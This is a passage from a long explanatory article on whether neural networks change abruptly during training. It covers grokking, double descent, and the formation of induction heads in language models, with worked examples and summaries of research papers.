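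Deleting the carry information from a network that could add raised its loss from under one billionth to 0.03, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference. The carries therefore mattered to the finished ability, but not every early feature did. Deleting the network's record of the next digit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition, though it was very damaging in 32-bit addition. Naidu and colleagues also found that many early features faded after the transition, so features that form during a flat stretch are not necessarily early versions of the final method.

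### Why memorised answers give way

A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss, either by becoming more confident or by using smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built their account of grokking on this trade-off. With weight decay, training in effect reduces

*L* = (loss on the answers) + ½α × (sum of squared weights),

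where α sets the strength of the decay. They call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. In their account, grokking occurs if a network can contain both a memorising circuit and a general one, the general one is more efficient, and the general one takes longer to learn. The network then memorises first and switches to the cheaper general circuit later.

In a small simulation testing these conditions, the network never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, and it generalised with no delay when it learned both circuits at the same speed.

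The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit must store every new example, while a general circuit already covers them. In the simplest case, if memorising costs *m* per example and the general method costs *g* in total, the two break even at *g*/*m* examples. Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

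- A network that has grokked should lose its ability if it continues training on a small enough subset of the data. They confirmed this and called it ungrokking.
- Near the break-even point, a network should make a delayed improvement that stops short of perfect accuracy. They observed such a network level off at 83% on the test data.

These successful predictions are good evidence for the theory. They also make the transition look less like a breakthrough, since the network moves toward whichever solution is more efficient for the amount of data it has, and moves back if it is then trained on less data.

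### Does the plot exaggerate the jump?

In the most famous example, grokking looks sudden largely because the training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase takes up the same width on such an axis, so if the plot runs from one step to one million, the stretch from 100,000 to one million fills a sixth of the width. On an ordinary axis, that stretch would fill 90% of the width, memorisation would look like a vertical line at the left edge, and the improvement on new equations could occupy most of the plot. The reported figures do not show how evenly the improvement was spread over those 900,000 steps, so much of it may have come in a shorter burst.

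However, the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed has a clear bend even when measured in ordinary epochs. Test loss stayed high for 9,400 epochs and then fell over the next 4,600, which is more than three times as long as memorisation took. If a three-month training run had the same proportions, the improvement would take about a month, though nobody has shown that large runs follow this pattern.

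Coarse scoring can exaggerate a jump too. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so it can leap when the underlying scores shift only slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a sharp change in a plotted metric is evidence of a real regime change only after researchers have ruled out such artefacts. In this case the test loss, which gives partial credit, also fell sharply. The jump in test performance was therefore real, although it was slower than the usual picture suggests and followed a long period of hidden progress.

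### Could an observer have seen it coming?

Hidden progress is little help to someone who sees only a network's behaviour. Anyone who tested this network on new pairs during its first 9,400 epochs would have seen it fail, with no sign that it was about to improve.

The progress measures would not have helped during training either. To calculate restricted loss, the researchers needed the five key frequencies, which differ between runs and which they obtained from the finished network. They mention a version of excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies, but even this requires knowing in advance that the network will learn to add by rotation. They acknowledge having no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

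Predicting these transitions before they happen remained a largely unsolved problem in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Researchers study the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply it to saved copies of the network from earlier in training.

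Some signals do not require knowledge of the final algorithm:

- Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* describes work by Irina Rish's team at the Université de Montréal, which found that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later grokked. Rish suggests using this to abandon unpromising runs.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks a measure of the shape of the loss around the network's current weights. The measure changed before grokking in modular arithmetic and in two language-like tasks. At the slowest training speeds, the lead fraction was above 95%, so the warning came very early in the wait.
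- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law for the time a network takes to grok, from a study of 356 runs. The formula explains about 73% of the variation in the logarithm of that time. Among networks that had not yet grokked, the chance of doing so soon rose mildly as training went on.

The oscillations and the geometric measure are more useful for predicting whether a network will grok than when it will. The power law estimates the time, but it leaves over a quarter of the variation unexplained and comes from runs on addition and division, where researchers could already expect grokking under suitable settings. Applying any of these methods to an unknown ability in a large model would be much harder.

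These results give some support to the argument from unpredictability, because a flat test score is weak evidence that nothing is changing inside a network. They give less support to the argument that AI research could make a similar leap. In the experiments where researchers looked inside the network, the abrupt improvement followed a long accumulation of partial progress that didn't show up in the test score. AI researchers, by contrast, can often see and copy one another's partial successes.

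### The conditions grokking needs

Grokking, in its standard form, requires a limited set of training examples, many repetitions of them and usually some form of regularisation.

Networks grok only when the amount of training data falls within a fairly narrow range. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 113, networks grokked when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more they generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 401, the researchers could not produce grokking. Networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 5% or 10% never generalised.

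Small changes in the amount of training data can greatly change the delay. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that, for networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% of the table would multiply the wait by between five and eight.

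Repetition matters because memorising old examples does not help a network that always receives new ones. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using new random pairs at each step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. When the researchers restricted another network to 700 examples, it grokked. The first network still learned the individual digits of the answer in separate abrupt steps. Limited data creates the long gap between training and test performance, but a skill can form abruptly without that gap.

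Regularisation often helps networks grok, but they do not strictly need it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it. Weight decay worked, as did moderate dropout (randomly switching off some units during training), but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Yet Power and colleagues' most famous run used no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It attributes the failure to grok in one image task to rounding errors, which became severe when the weights were large and which weight decay reduced. A modified training method without weight decay made networks grok modular addition faster than the best weight decay setting did.

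Researchers can also produce grokking outside arithmetic, but they generally have to set up the training to cause it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data but generalises poorly until the weights shrink. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that these demonstrations rely on greatly inflated starting weights, and reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

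According to Communications of the ACM, a team at Rice University found delayed improvement in image networks by testing them on images altered in ways that people cannot see but that confuse networks. Accuracy on these images rose late in training. Researchers had not seen the effect on ordinary test images. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as almost exclusive to closed problems like modular arithmetic, though general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. They add that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale language model training.

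Grokking also doesn't always involve a circuit with several parts. Miller and colleagues found it in linear regression and other simple statistical methods, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs to the data. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, produced it in a classifier that only weights its inputs and adds them up. The delay arises because training nearly stops near a slightly suboptimal solution, and close to a critical point it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. Beck and colleagues see this as support for the conjecture that grokking generally occurs near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data and where double descent peaks.

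## Does double descent show a leap in ability?

Most of the steep fall in error after the peak of double descent only reverses the rise that led to the peak, though the fall can look like a sudden gain in ability.

### The shape of the curve

Statistics textbooks have long taught that a model can be too big. A model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its data, and one with too many also fits accidental details, so a plot of test error against size is U-shaped. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the plot to much larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they trained a simple network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could combine. Test error followed the U up to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network was just able to fit every training image and did no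 better than guessing on new ones. With more features, the error fell again, eventually to below the lowest point of the U.

Belkin and colleagues found double descent in collections of decision trees as well as in neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back to about three decades before their work.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in modern networks along three different axes:

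- **Model size.** They trained image classifiers of increasing width on photographs, 15% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. Test error peaked at the width where the classifier could just fit the training set.
- **Training time.** The test error of a single large classifier fell, rose as it began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again.
- **Amount of data.** Some transformers translated German into English worse after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000.

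"Deep Double Descent" explains the effects of model size, training time and dataset size with one quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a given network and training procedure can fit almost perfectly. A bigger network or longer training increases this number, and test error tends to peak where it equals the number of training examples. Adding data moves the peak towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it.

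Mislabelled data makes the peak much more pronounced. Without it, Nakkiran and colleagues still found some peaks over model size, but none over training time in any setting they tested. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that the training-time version has a separate cause. Parts of a network learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and these curves add up to one with two dips.

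### Why the error peaks

At the peak, effectively only one setting of the weights fits the training data, and any noise in the data can distort it badly. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, and the only training point has *x* = 0.1 and a measurement error of 0.5, so that *y* = 0.7. The only weight that fits is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. Dividing by 0.1 turns an error of 0.5 in the data into an error of 5 in the weight.

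A second model also takes an irrelevant input, which happens to equal 1 at this data point. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the point, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.07 and 0.69. If new inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the average squared error is 25 for the first model and 4.2 for the second, which uses this pair. The extra parameter removes most of the error, but the second model has still learned almost nothing, since always predicting zero would give an error of 4.

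Training a large network by gradient descent similarly tends to favour small weights. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post about Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, fits a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few points and gets a curve close to the true one. It recommends going "all in" on overfitting rather than "barely overfitting".

### The least-squares case

Linear regression with many weights follows the same pattern, and its error has an exact formula. Let *g* be the number of parameters divided by the number of data points, *s* the variance of the noise, and *r* the sum of the squared true weights. The inputs are again independent with mean zero and variance one. When several solutions fit, the procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The excess error, meaning the average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise in new data, is

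*s* · *g*/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1, and

*r*(1 − 1/*g*) + *s*/(*g* − 1) when *g* is above 1.

Below the threshold, least squares gets the true weights right on average, so the error comes only from noise. With *p* parameters, *n* data points and normally distributed inputs, the error averages *s* · *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1), which approaches the first formula as *n* and *p* grow. Above the threshold, *n* data points determine the true weights along only *n* of *p* directions. The smallest solution is zero along the others, so it misses a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the signal. The noise term is now *s* · *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1), which shrinks as the fit to the noise is spread over more parameters. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves both formulas in the limit of large *n* and *p*, without requiring normally distributed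 inputs.

They also give the error for ridge regression, a form of regularisation that adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error on the training data. The best λ is *s* · *g*/*r*. For a model with 1,000 parameters, *s* = 1 and *r* = 5, the results are:

| Data points | *g* | Excess error without regularisation | Excess error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
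| 909 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Without regularisation, going from 500 data points to 909 triples the error, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With the best λ, more data always helps and the peak disappears. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that for certain linear models, well-tuned regularisation makes performance improve steadily as either the data or the model grows. In the paper's experiments, it also reduced the peak in neural networks.

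The unregularised formula gives an infinite error at *g* = 1. In the limit of infinitely many parameters, the peak in error is therefore a true singularity, as a physicist's definition of a phase transition requires, but the model performs worst there.

### Recovery from the peak

As *g* goes from 1.1 to 2 in this example, the error falls by two-thirds, but it is still 3.5 times as high as it was at *g* = 0.5. The lowest error past the threshold is about 3.47, at *g* ≈ 1.8, after which the error climbs back towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. No model on this second descent would set a record, so none would count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

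The second descent sometimes takes the error below its earlier minimum, as it did with the handwritten digits. Hastie and colleagues reproduce this in a model where many noisy inputs all measure the same few hidden quantities. Each additional input helps average out the noise, so the largest models perform best. But with the best regularisation, the error in this model falls steadily with size, with no steep drop after the threshold.

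Stopping training early usually removes the peak as well. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of the double descent effects they studied do not occur if training stops at the best moment, though in one case test error still peaked as model size increased. A developer who keeps the best saved copy of a network would rarely encounter double descent over training time, except as a period when further training seemed to make the network worse.

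### Do language models reach the peak?

A language model that reads its training text once should stay far from the peak. A common recipe uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, so *g* would be 0.05 if each token counted as one data point. That count is crude, but a better one would probably put the threshold even further away. Belkin and colleagues point out that a network choosing among *K* answers needs roughly *K* parameters per example to fit all its training data, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The model also cannot memorise a passage before seeing it, so on a single pass its training loss is a fair measure of how well it predicts new text.

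*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* observes that double descent generally does not appear in published scaling studies, and suggests regularisation as the reason. Training for a single pass over the data would alone be enough to explain its absence.

But developers are running short of good text and have begun to repeat it. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which the first few passes over a dataset were about as useful as fresh data, and further passes helped less and less. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, and is greater for larger models and smaller datasets.

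A peak in test loss does appear when developers repeat a small part of the training data many times. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens, part of which came from a small repeated subset. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the loss stayed level for a long period instead of rising. At 10%, the final loss was highest when the subset was repeated an intermediate number of times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one with 400 million.

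Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at the peak the model can only just memorise the repeated text, and uses much of its capacity to do so. Repetition most harmed the model's ability to copy from earlier text. With 3% repeated data, the worst repeat count reduced the model's effective size by at most 15% on ordinary text, but by up to a factor of three on a copying test. Repetition also disproportionately damaged the model's induction heads.

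*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer methods and six models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeats again made up 10% of the tokens. At the worst repeat count, the loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens, which had the same effect on loss as training with a third less computation. The paper also found a similar peak in linear regression with duplicated examples, so the peak does not depend on anything specific to transformers.

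In these experiments, the number of repeats that did the most harm was almost inversely proportional to model size. Extended to larger models, the fitted formula gives about six repeats at 10 billion parameters and less than one beyond about 60 billion, which makes no sense, so Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions about very large models. Still, the trend suggests that it could take far fewer repeats to harm a frontier model than a small one.

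Even so, recovering from such a peak would not be a large leap. Removing the worst repetition from the 344-million-parameter run would improve the model as much as a 1.5-fold increase in computation. Training computation is growing fivefold a year, so that equals roughly three months of growth. The share of computation wasted rose with model size in these experiments, from 19% to 33%, so it could be greater at the frontier. But removing the repetition would still only restore the performance the model would have had with clean data.

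### Is grokking a kind of double descent?

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking and double descent have the same cause. In their account, a network first learns rules of thumb that generalise fairly well, then memorises answers, which generalise badly, and eventually replaces these with patterns that are slower to learn but generalise well. If the rules of thumb are good, test performance rises, dips and rises again, as in double descent. If they are nearly useless, performance stays close to chance until the network learns the slower patterns, as in grokking.

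They modelled each pattern as an S-shaped curve and could turn one effect into the other by changing only the eventual accuracy of the first and third kinds of pattern. They also trained networks on the original grokking task, division modulo 97, and found a small early bump in test accuracy because the networks had learned that zero divided by anything is zero. That rule covers one equation in 97, enough to raise accuracy from about 1% to about 2%. As the networks memorised their training data, accuracy on the remaining test questions fell below chance.

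Nanda, whose study of modular addition appears in the previous section, was not convinced that grokking and double descent are related. He found double descent over model size and amount of data more interesting than double descent over training time, and thought neither applied to grokking. Double descent over training time starts with an improvement, but his network started at the level of random guessing, so he did not count the later rise in its test loss as double descent. He did think grokking and double descent might both involve competition between memorising and general circuits.

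Davies and colleagues' results partly address these doubts. The early bump is a first improvement, though a tiny one. Davies and colleagues also found grokking as model size increased. After 400,000 training steps, networks of intermediate width had fitted the training data but failed on new equations, while wider ones succeeded.

The effects of weight decay are harder to explain if grokking and double descent have a common cause. Weight decay speeds up grokking, but in double descent it can stop a network from learning the slower patterns at all. Davies and colleagues can only speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorisation.

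Other papers also try to explain grokking and double descent together. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extends the idea of competing circuits to model size, and predicts that double descent disappears when training data is plentiful. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses, and finds that in both effects, the number used on training examples diverges from the number used on new ones as test error falls. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews several of these accounts and concludes that researchers still do not fully understand how deep networks generalise in double descent.

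Even if grokking and double descent had a common cause, that would not make double descent better evidence for a leap. A network that groks gains an ability it never had, while one in the second descent mostly regains performance it had lost.

### Do bigger models grok harder?

The argument that a planning circuit could form abruptly during training came with the claim that larger models and more data make grokking stronger and faster. The main evidence for that claim was a plot by Nakkiran and colleagues of test error against model size and training time. In the plot, larger models reach a ridge of high error earlier and cross it in fewer epochs.

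The ridge comes from image classifiers trained with 15% of their labels wrong. Its narrowness means that larger classifiers recover sooner from fitting those labels, but it is weak evidence of how abruptly a network acquires a new ability. The part of the claim about data conflicts with the grokking experiments, in which more data shortened the delay and eventually eliminated it.

Davies and colleagues provide some support for the part about size, since their wider networks learned to divide in fewer steps than narrower ones needed. That is evidence that larger networks grok sooner, but not that they make a bigger jump. No network can score above 100% on a single arithmetic task.

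## Do large language models change suddenly during training?

Language models go through one abrupt change early in training, when they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Researchers have seen this change in models of very different sizes, and it is large enough to be visible in the overall loss. Most of the other abrupt changes they have found involve a single ability and barely affect the overall loss.

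### How an induction head works

A transformer uses components called attention heads to carry information from one part of a text to another. At each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then brings in information from the tokens with the highest weights.

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, two heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley":

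1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. An induction head, in the later layer, searches for a position whose record matches the current token, "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word.

The second head can't do this alone. A head compares only the information stored at two positions, and without the first head, the position of "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head.

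### The phase change in 34 models

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They saved 200 snapshots of each of the small models, which had one to six layers. The full-scale series had six models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained no model on the same text twice, so the change they found is not standard grokking.

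*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. In the full-scale models, this score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) Since *e*^0.4 is about 1.5, a score of 0.4 means that the geometric average of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high for the 500th token as for the 50th. For the larger models, the rise took about 1–2% of the training run. Induction heads formed during the same period.

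The overall loss curve has a small bump at this point, the only part of the run where it does not flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues find this striking because the curve averages over so many tokens that learning a skill such as arithmetic would barely change it.

The change improved some predictions and made others worse. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

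After the phase change, the score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models still predicted every part of a passage better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. By this measure, the jump does not grow with model size. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same gain may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so the larger models may be doing something more sophisticated.

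### How strong is the evidence?

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues ran two further tests.

In the first, they changed the transformer so that each head could mix information about the previous token into its comparisons, which lets one layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models, which had never gone through the phase change, now did, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

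In the second test, Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from their small models. In the models with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. The result was less conclusive for small models that also had the other layers of a normal transformer. They did not run this test on the full-scale models, where their evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together.

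The full-scale models also had too few snapshots to show how sudden the change was. Olsson and colleagues saved one each time the number of training steps doubled, which gave 14 or 15 per model. One snapshot was taken at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later. A rise spread evenly over that interval would look the same as one that took a few hundred steps.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) later found evidence of a rapid change in another family of language models, Pythia, which has public snapshots from throughout training. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which it could not have memorised. The 12-billion-parameter model failed almost completely up to step 512 of 143,000 but had begun to succeed by step 1,000. The log-probability of the right token, which gives partial credit, also rose sharply between these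 two snapshots, so coarse scoring does not explain the sudden improvement.

Even here, the interval between snapshots limits what we can tell about the shape of the rise. The ability also took longer to spread to rare tokens. At step 1,000 the model copied common tokens much better than rare ones. This gap narrowed over the next few thousand steps but never closed, which conflicts with the claim by Olsson and colleagues that an induction head's rule works for any tokens.

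Harder uses of context improved gradually. Niu and colleagues gave the Pythia models a few translated words and asked them to translate another. Performance did not rise rapidly between steps 512 and 1,000, and it kept improving until late in training. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute learning from examples mainly to a different kind of head, which develops out of induction heads with further training. The phase change therefore produces a basic copying skill, and much of what people value in in-context learning develops later and more slowly.

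### Why the heads form abruptly

The parts of an induction head depend on one another, like those of the arithmetic circuits that grok. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling parts of a small network while it trained.

Their two-layer transformer was given two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third picture of one of the same characters. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could only get the answer from the context. It soon learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

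Singh and colleagues next supplied some parts of the circuit ready-made from the start of training, and watched the network learn the rest. They concluded that three subcircuits interact:

- One attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- One matches the current picture with the copied record.
- One copies the correct label to the output.

The loss fell smoothly, with no plateau, when the network had only the last of these left to learn, and almost as smoothly when it had only the matching step left. The loss changed abruptly when the network had to learn interdependent parts together, as in the earlier calculation with three multiplied strengths. The timing also depended on the weakest part. Adding more kinds of character slowed the matching step, adding more labels slowed the copying step, and either delay postponed the whole transition.

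*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) shows that the training data determine whether the transition happens. Reddy's network also labelled items from examples in its context, but it could instead memorise each class's label. It relied more on context when there were many classes, when items within a class varied, and when the same class appeared repeatedly in one sequence. These conditions make memorising harder or copying labels from the context more useful. Once either method has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to teach the network the other.

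In Reddy's account, the network learns a series of operations in order, and each makes the next one learnable. The early operations improve performance only slightly. For example, with 32 possible labels and eight in the context, a network that has only learned to pick a label from the context raises its accuracy from about 3% to at most 12.5%. The loss drops suddenly when the network learns the last operations.

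The way transformers compute attention adds to the steepness. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which only one of *T* tokens matters. If that token scores *a* higher than every other, it receives a share of the attention equal to

1 / (1 + (*T* − 1)*e*^(−*a*)).

With 256 tokens, the share is 0.4% when *a* is 0, 10% when *a* is 3.3, and 90% when *a* is 7.7. The network first has to learn roughly what to do with the token's content, and it learns this slowly because it receives so little of that content. After that, the network learns to use the content better as its attention to the token grows, which in turn strengthens the attention. The loss therefore plateaus and then falls sharply, with a longer plateau for longer sequences.

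As in grokking, some progress comes before the visible jump. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that, in transformers learning mathematical tasks, attention to the right places increases gradually before the loss drops. During this period, the network's output is often repetitive. A network with several attention heads may go through more than one transition. In the setting that *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies, the heads first compete to learn the same dominant pattern and then specialise one after another.

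### A phase transition in the physicist's sense

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) show in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that one part of this process can meet the strict definition of a phase transition in the limit of an infinitely large network. They analyse a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token, the first half of an induction head. Their theory gives the most probable attention pattern for each amount of training data.

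With the standard form of attention, there are two possible patterns, one with little copying and one with much more. In one example, the two are equally probable at about 300 training examples. Beyond that, the pattern with more copying is more probable, so the best solution switches from one to the other without passing through the patterns in between. Physicists call this kind of change, which includes freezing, a first-order transition. Networks trained in the ordinary way also showed a sharp drop in loss near this point. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the copying pattern developed gradually.

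This transition happens as the amount of data increases, not over the steps of a training run. The result explains why copying can appear abruptly in a small part of a transformer, but it gives no evidence on whether many parts of a large model would switch together.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes similar switches using the local learning coefficient, a number that researchers can estimate during training. It measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ (ignoring a logarithmic factor), where λ is the local learning coefficient.

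For example, if a network has one weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum span a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the minimum is flatter and the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore indicates a simple solution that many weight settings can implement.

With *n* training examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the smallest value of approximately *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a coefficient λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 60. Bayesian learning favours the simple solution until 0.1*n* exceeds 50 ln *n*, at about 4,200 examples, and the complex one after that. The preferred solution changes abruptly even though the data accumulate one example at a time.

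Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this does not prove that real networks switch in the same way. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) still found the coefficient useful for dividing a training run into stages. They estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, and placed boundaries where it briefly levelled off. This gave five stages, in which the model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed induction heads. Most of the stages lasted thousands of steps, so a run can have distinct stages without sudden jumps between them.

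### Predicting when induction heads form

Developers can predict roughly when induction heads will form, now that they know what to look for. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 million to 350 million parameters and checked their results on existing models of up to 7 billion. If each step uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, the heads begin to form after about

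574,000 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

steps. The formula has no term for model size, because size made no significant difference. Its predictions correlated very closely with the observed timing (*r* = 0.986). Some examples show how much the settings matter:

| Passages per step | Tokens per passage | Steps before heads form | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
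| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |

This helps to explain why the models that Olsson and colleagues trained changed at similar points, since at that stage of training they all received about a million tokens per step, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens. But the formula predicts a change at about 0.4 billion tokens, while the small models changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion. One possible reason is that the small models' learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was rising until 1.5 billion tokens. The constant in the formula probably depends on such settings.

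Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues found that they did not form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, or when pairs of tokens seldom recurred. In one experiment, a tenth of the tokens were repeats of an earlier token in the same passage. Induction heads formed when the token that followed the first occurrence also followed the repeat at least 30% of the time, but not when it did so 20% of the time. Changing the number of repeated pairs affected how quickly the heads developed once they began to form, but had no significant effect on when they began.

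A forecast like this weakens the argument that transitions in training are inherently unpredictable. However, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to an ability that others had already discovered and measured, and no one could have used it to discover induction heads.

### Abrupt changes in single abilities

Many smaller abilities also appear abruptly, at times that differ between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size trained from different random starting weights.

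One task was to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two snapshots, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. Versions of the same model made this jump at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps in other tasks, including one in which the model had to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

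The finding about size need not contradict the formula for induction heads, in which size has no effect, because the two studies measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when a head first began to attend to the right place. Baherwani and colleagues required the right answer to become the model's top prediction, which may take longer in a small model.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what the models had been missing. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after a leap into the snapshot just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was therefore already nearly ready for the task and lacked only the right connections between tokens.

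These leaps are hard to see in the overall loss, which remained smooth. Each test used a single prompt, and other prompts for the same ability changed at slightly different times, so a score for that ability across prompts would rise more gradually than these curves. In a much simpler setting, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 input bits. There, the total loss did fall in visible steps as the network learned the outputs separately. When they biased its attention toward the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

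Barez and colleagues describe two related cases. During a sharp drop in the loss, language models that predict hidden words developed attention patterns that follow grammatical structure. Their scores on a grammar test improved later. In a study of factual knowledge, models formed circuits for recalling facts during a plateau, then improved rapidly. The grammatical case is one of the few besides induction heads in which the change was visible in the loss on the training task.

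### Does grokking occur in pretraining?

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, usually uses each text about once. The model therefore has no fixed set of training questions to master early and no matching test questions on which to improve later. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining have to construct substitutes for these two sets.

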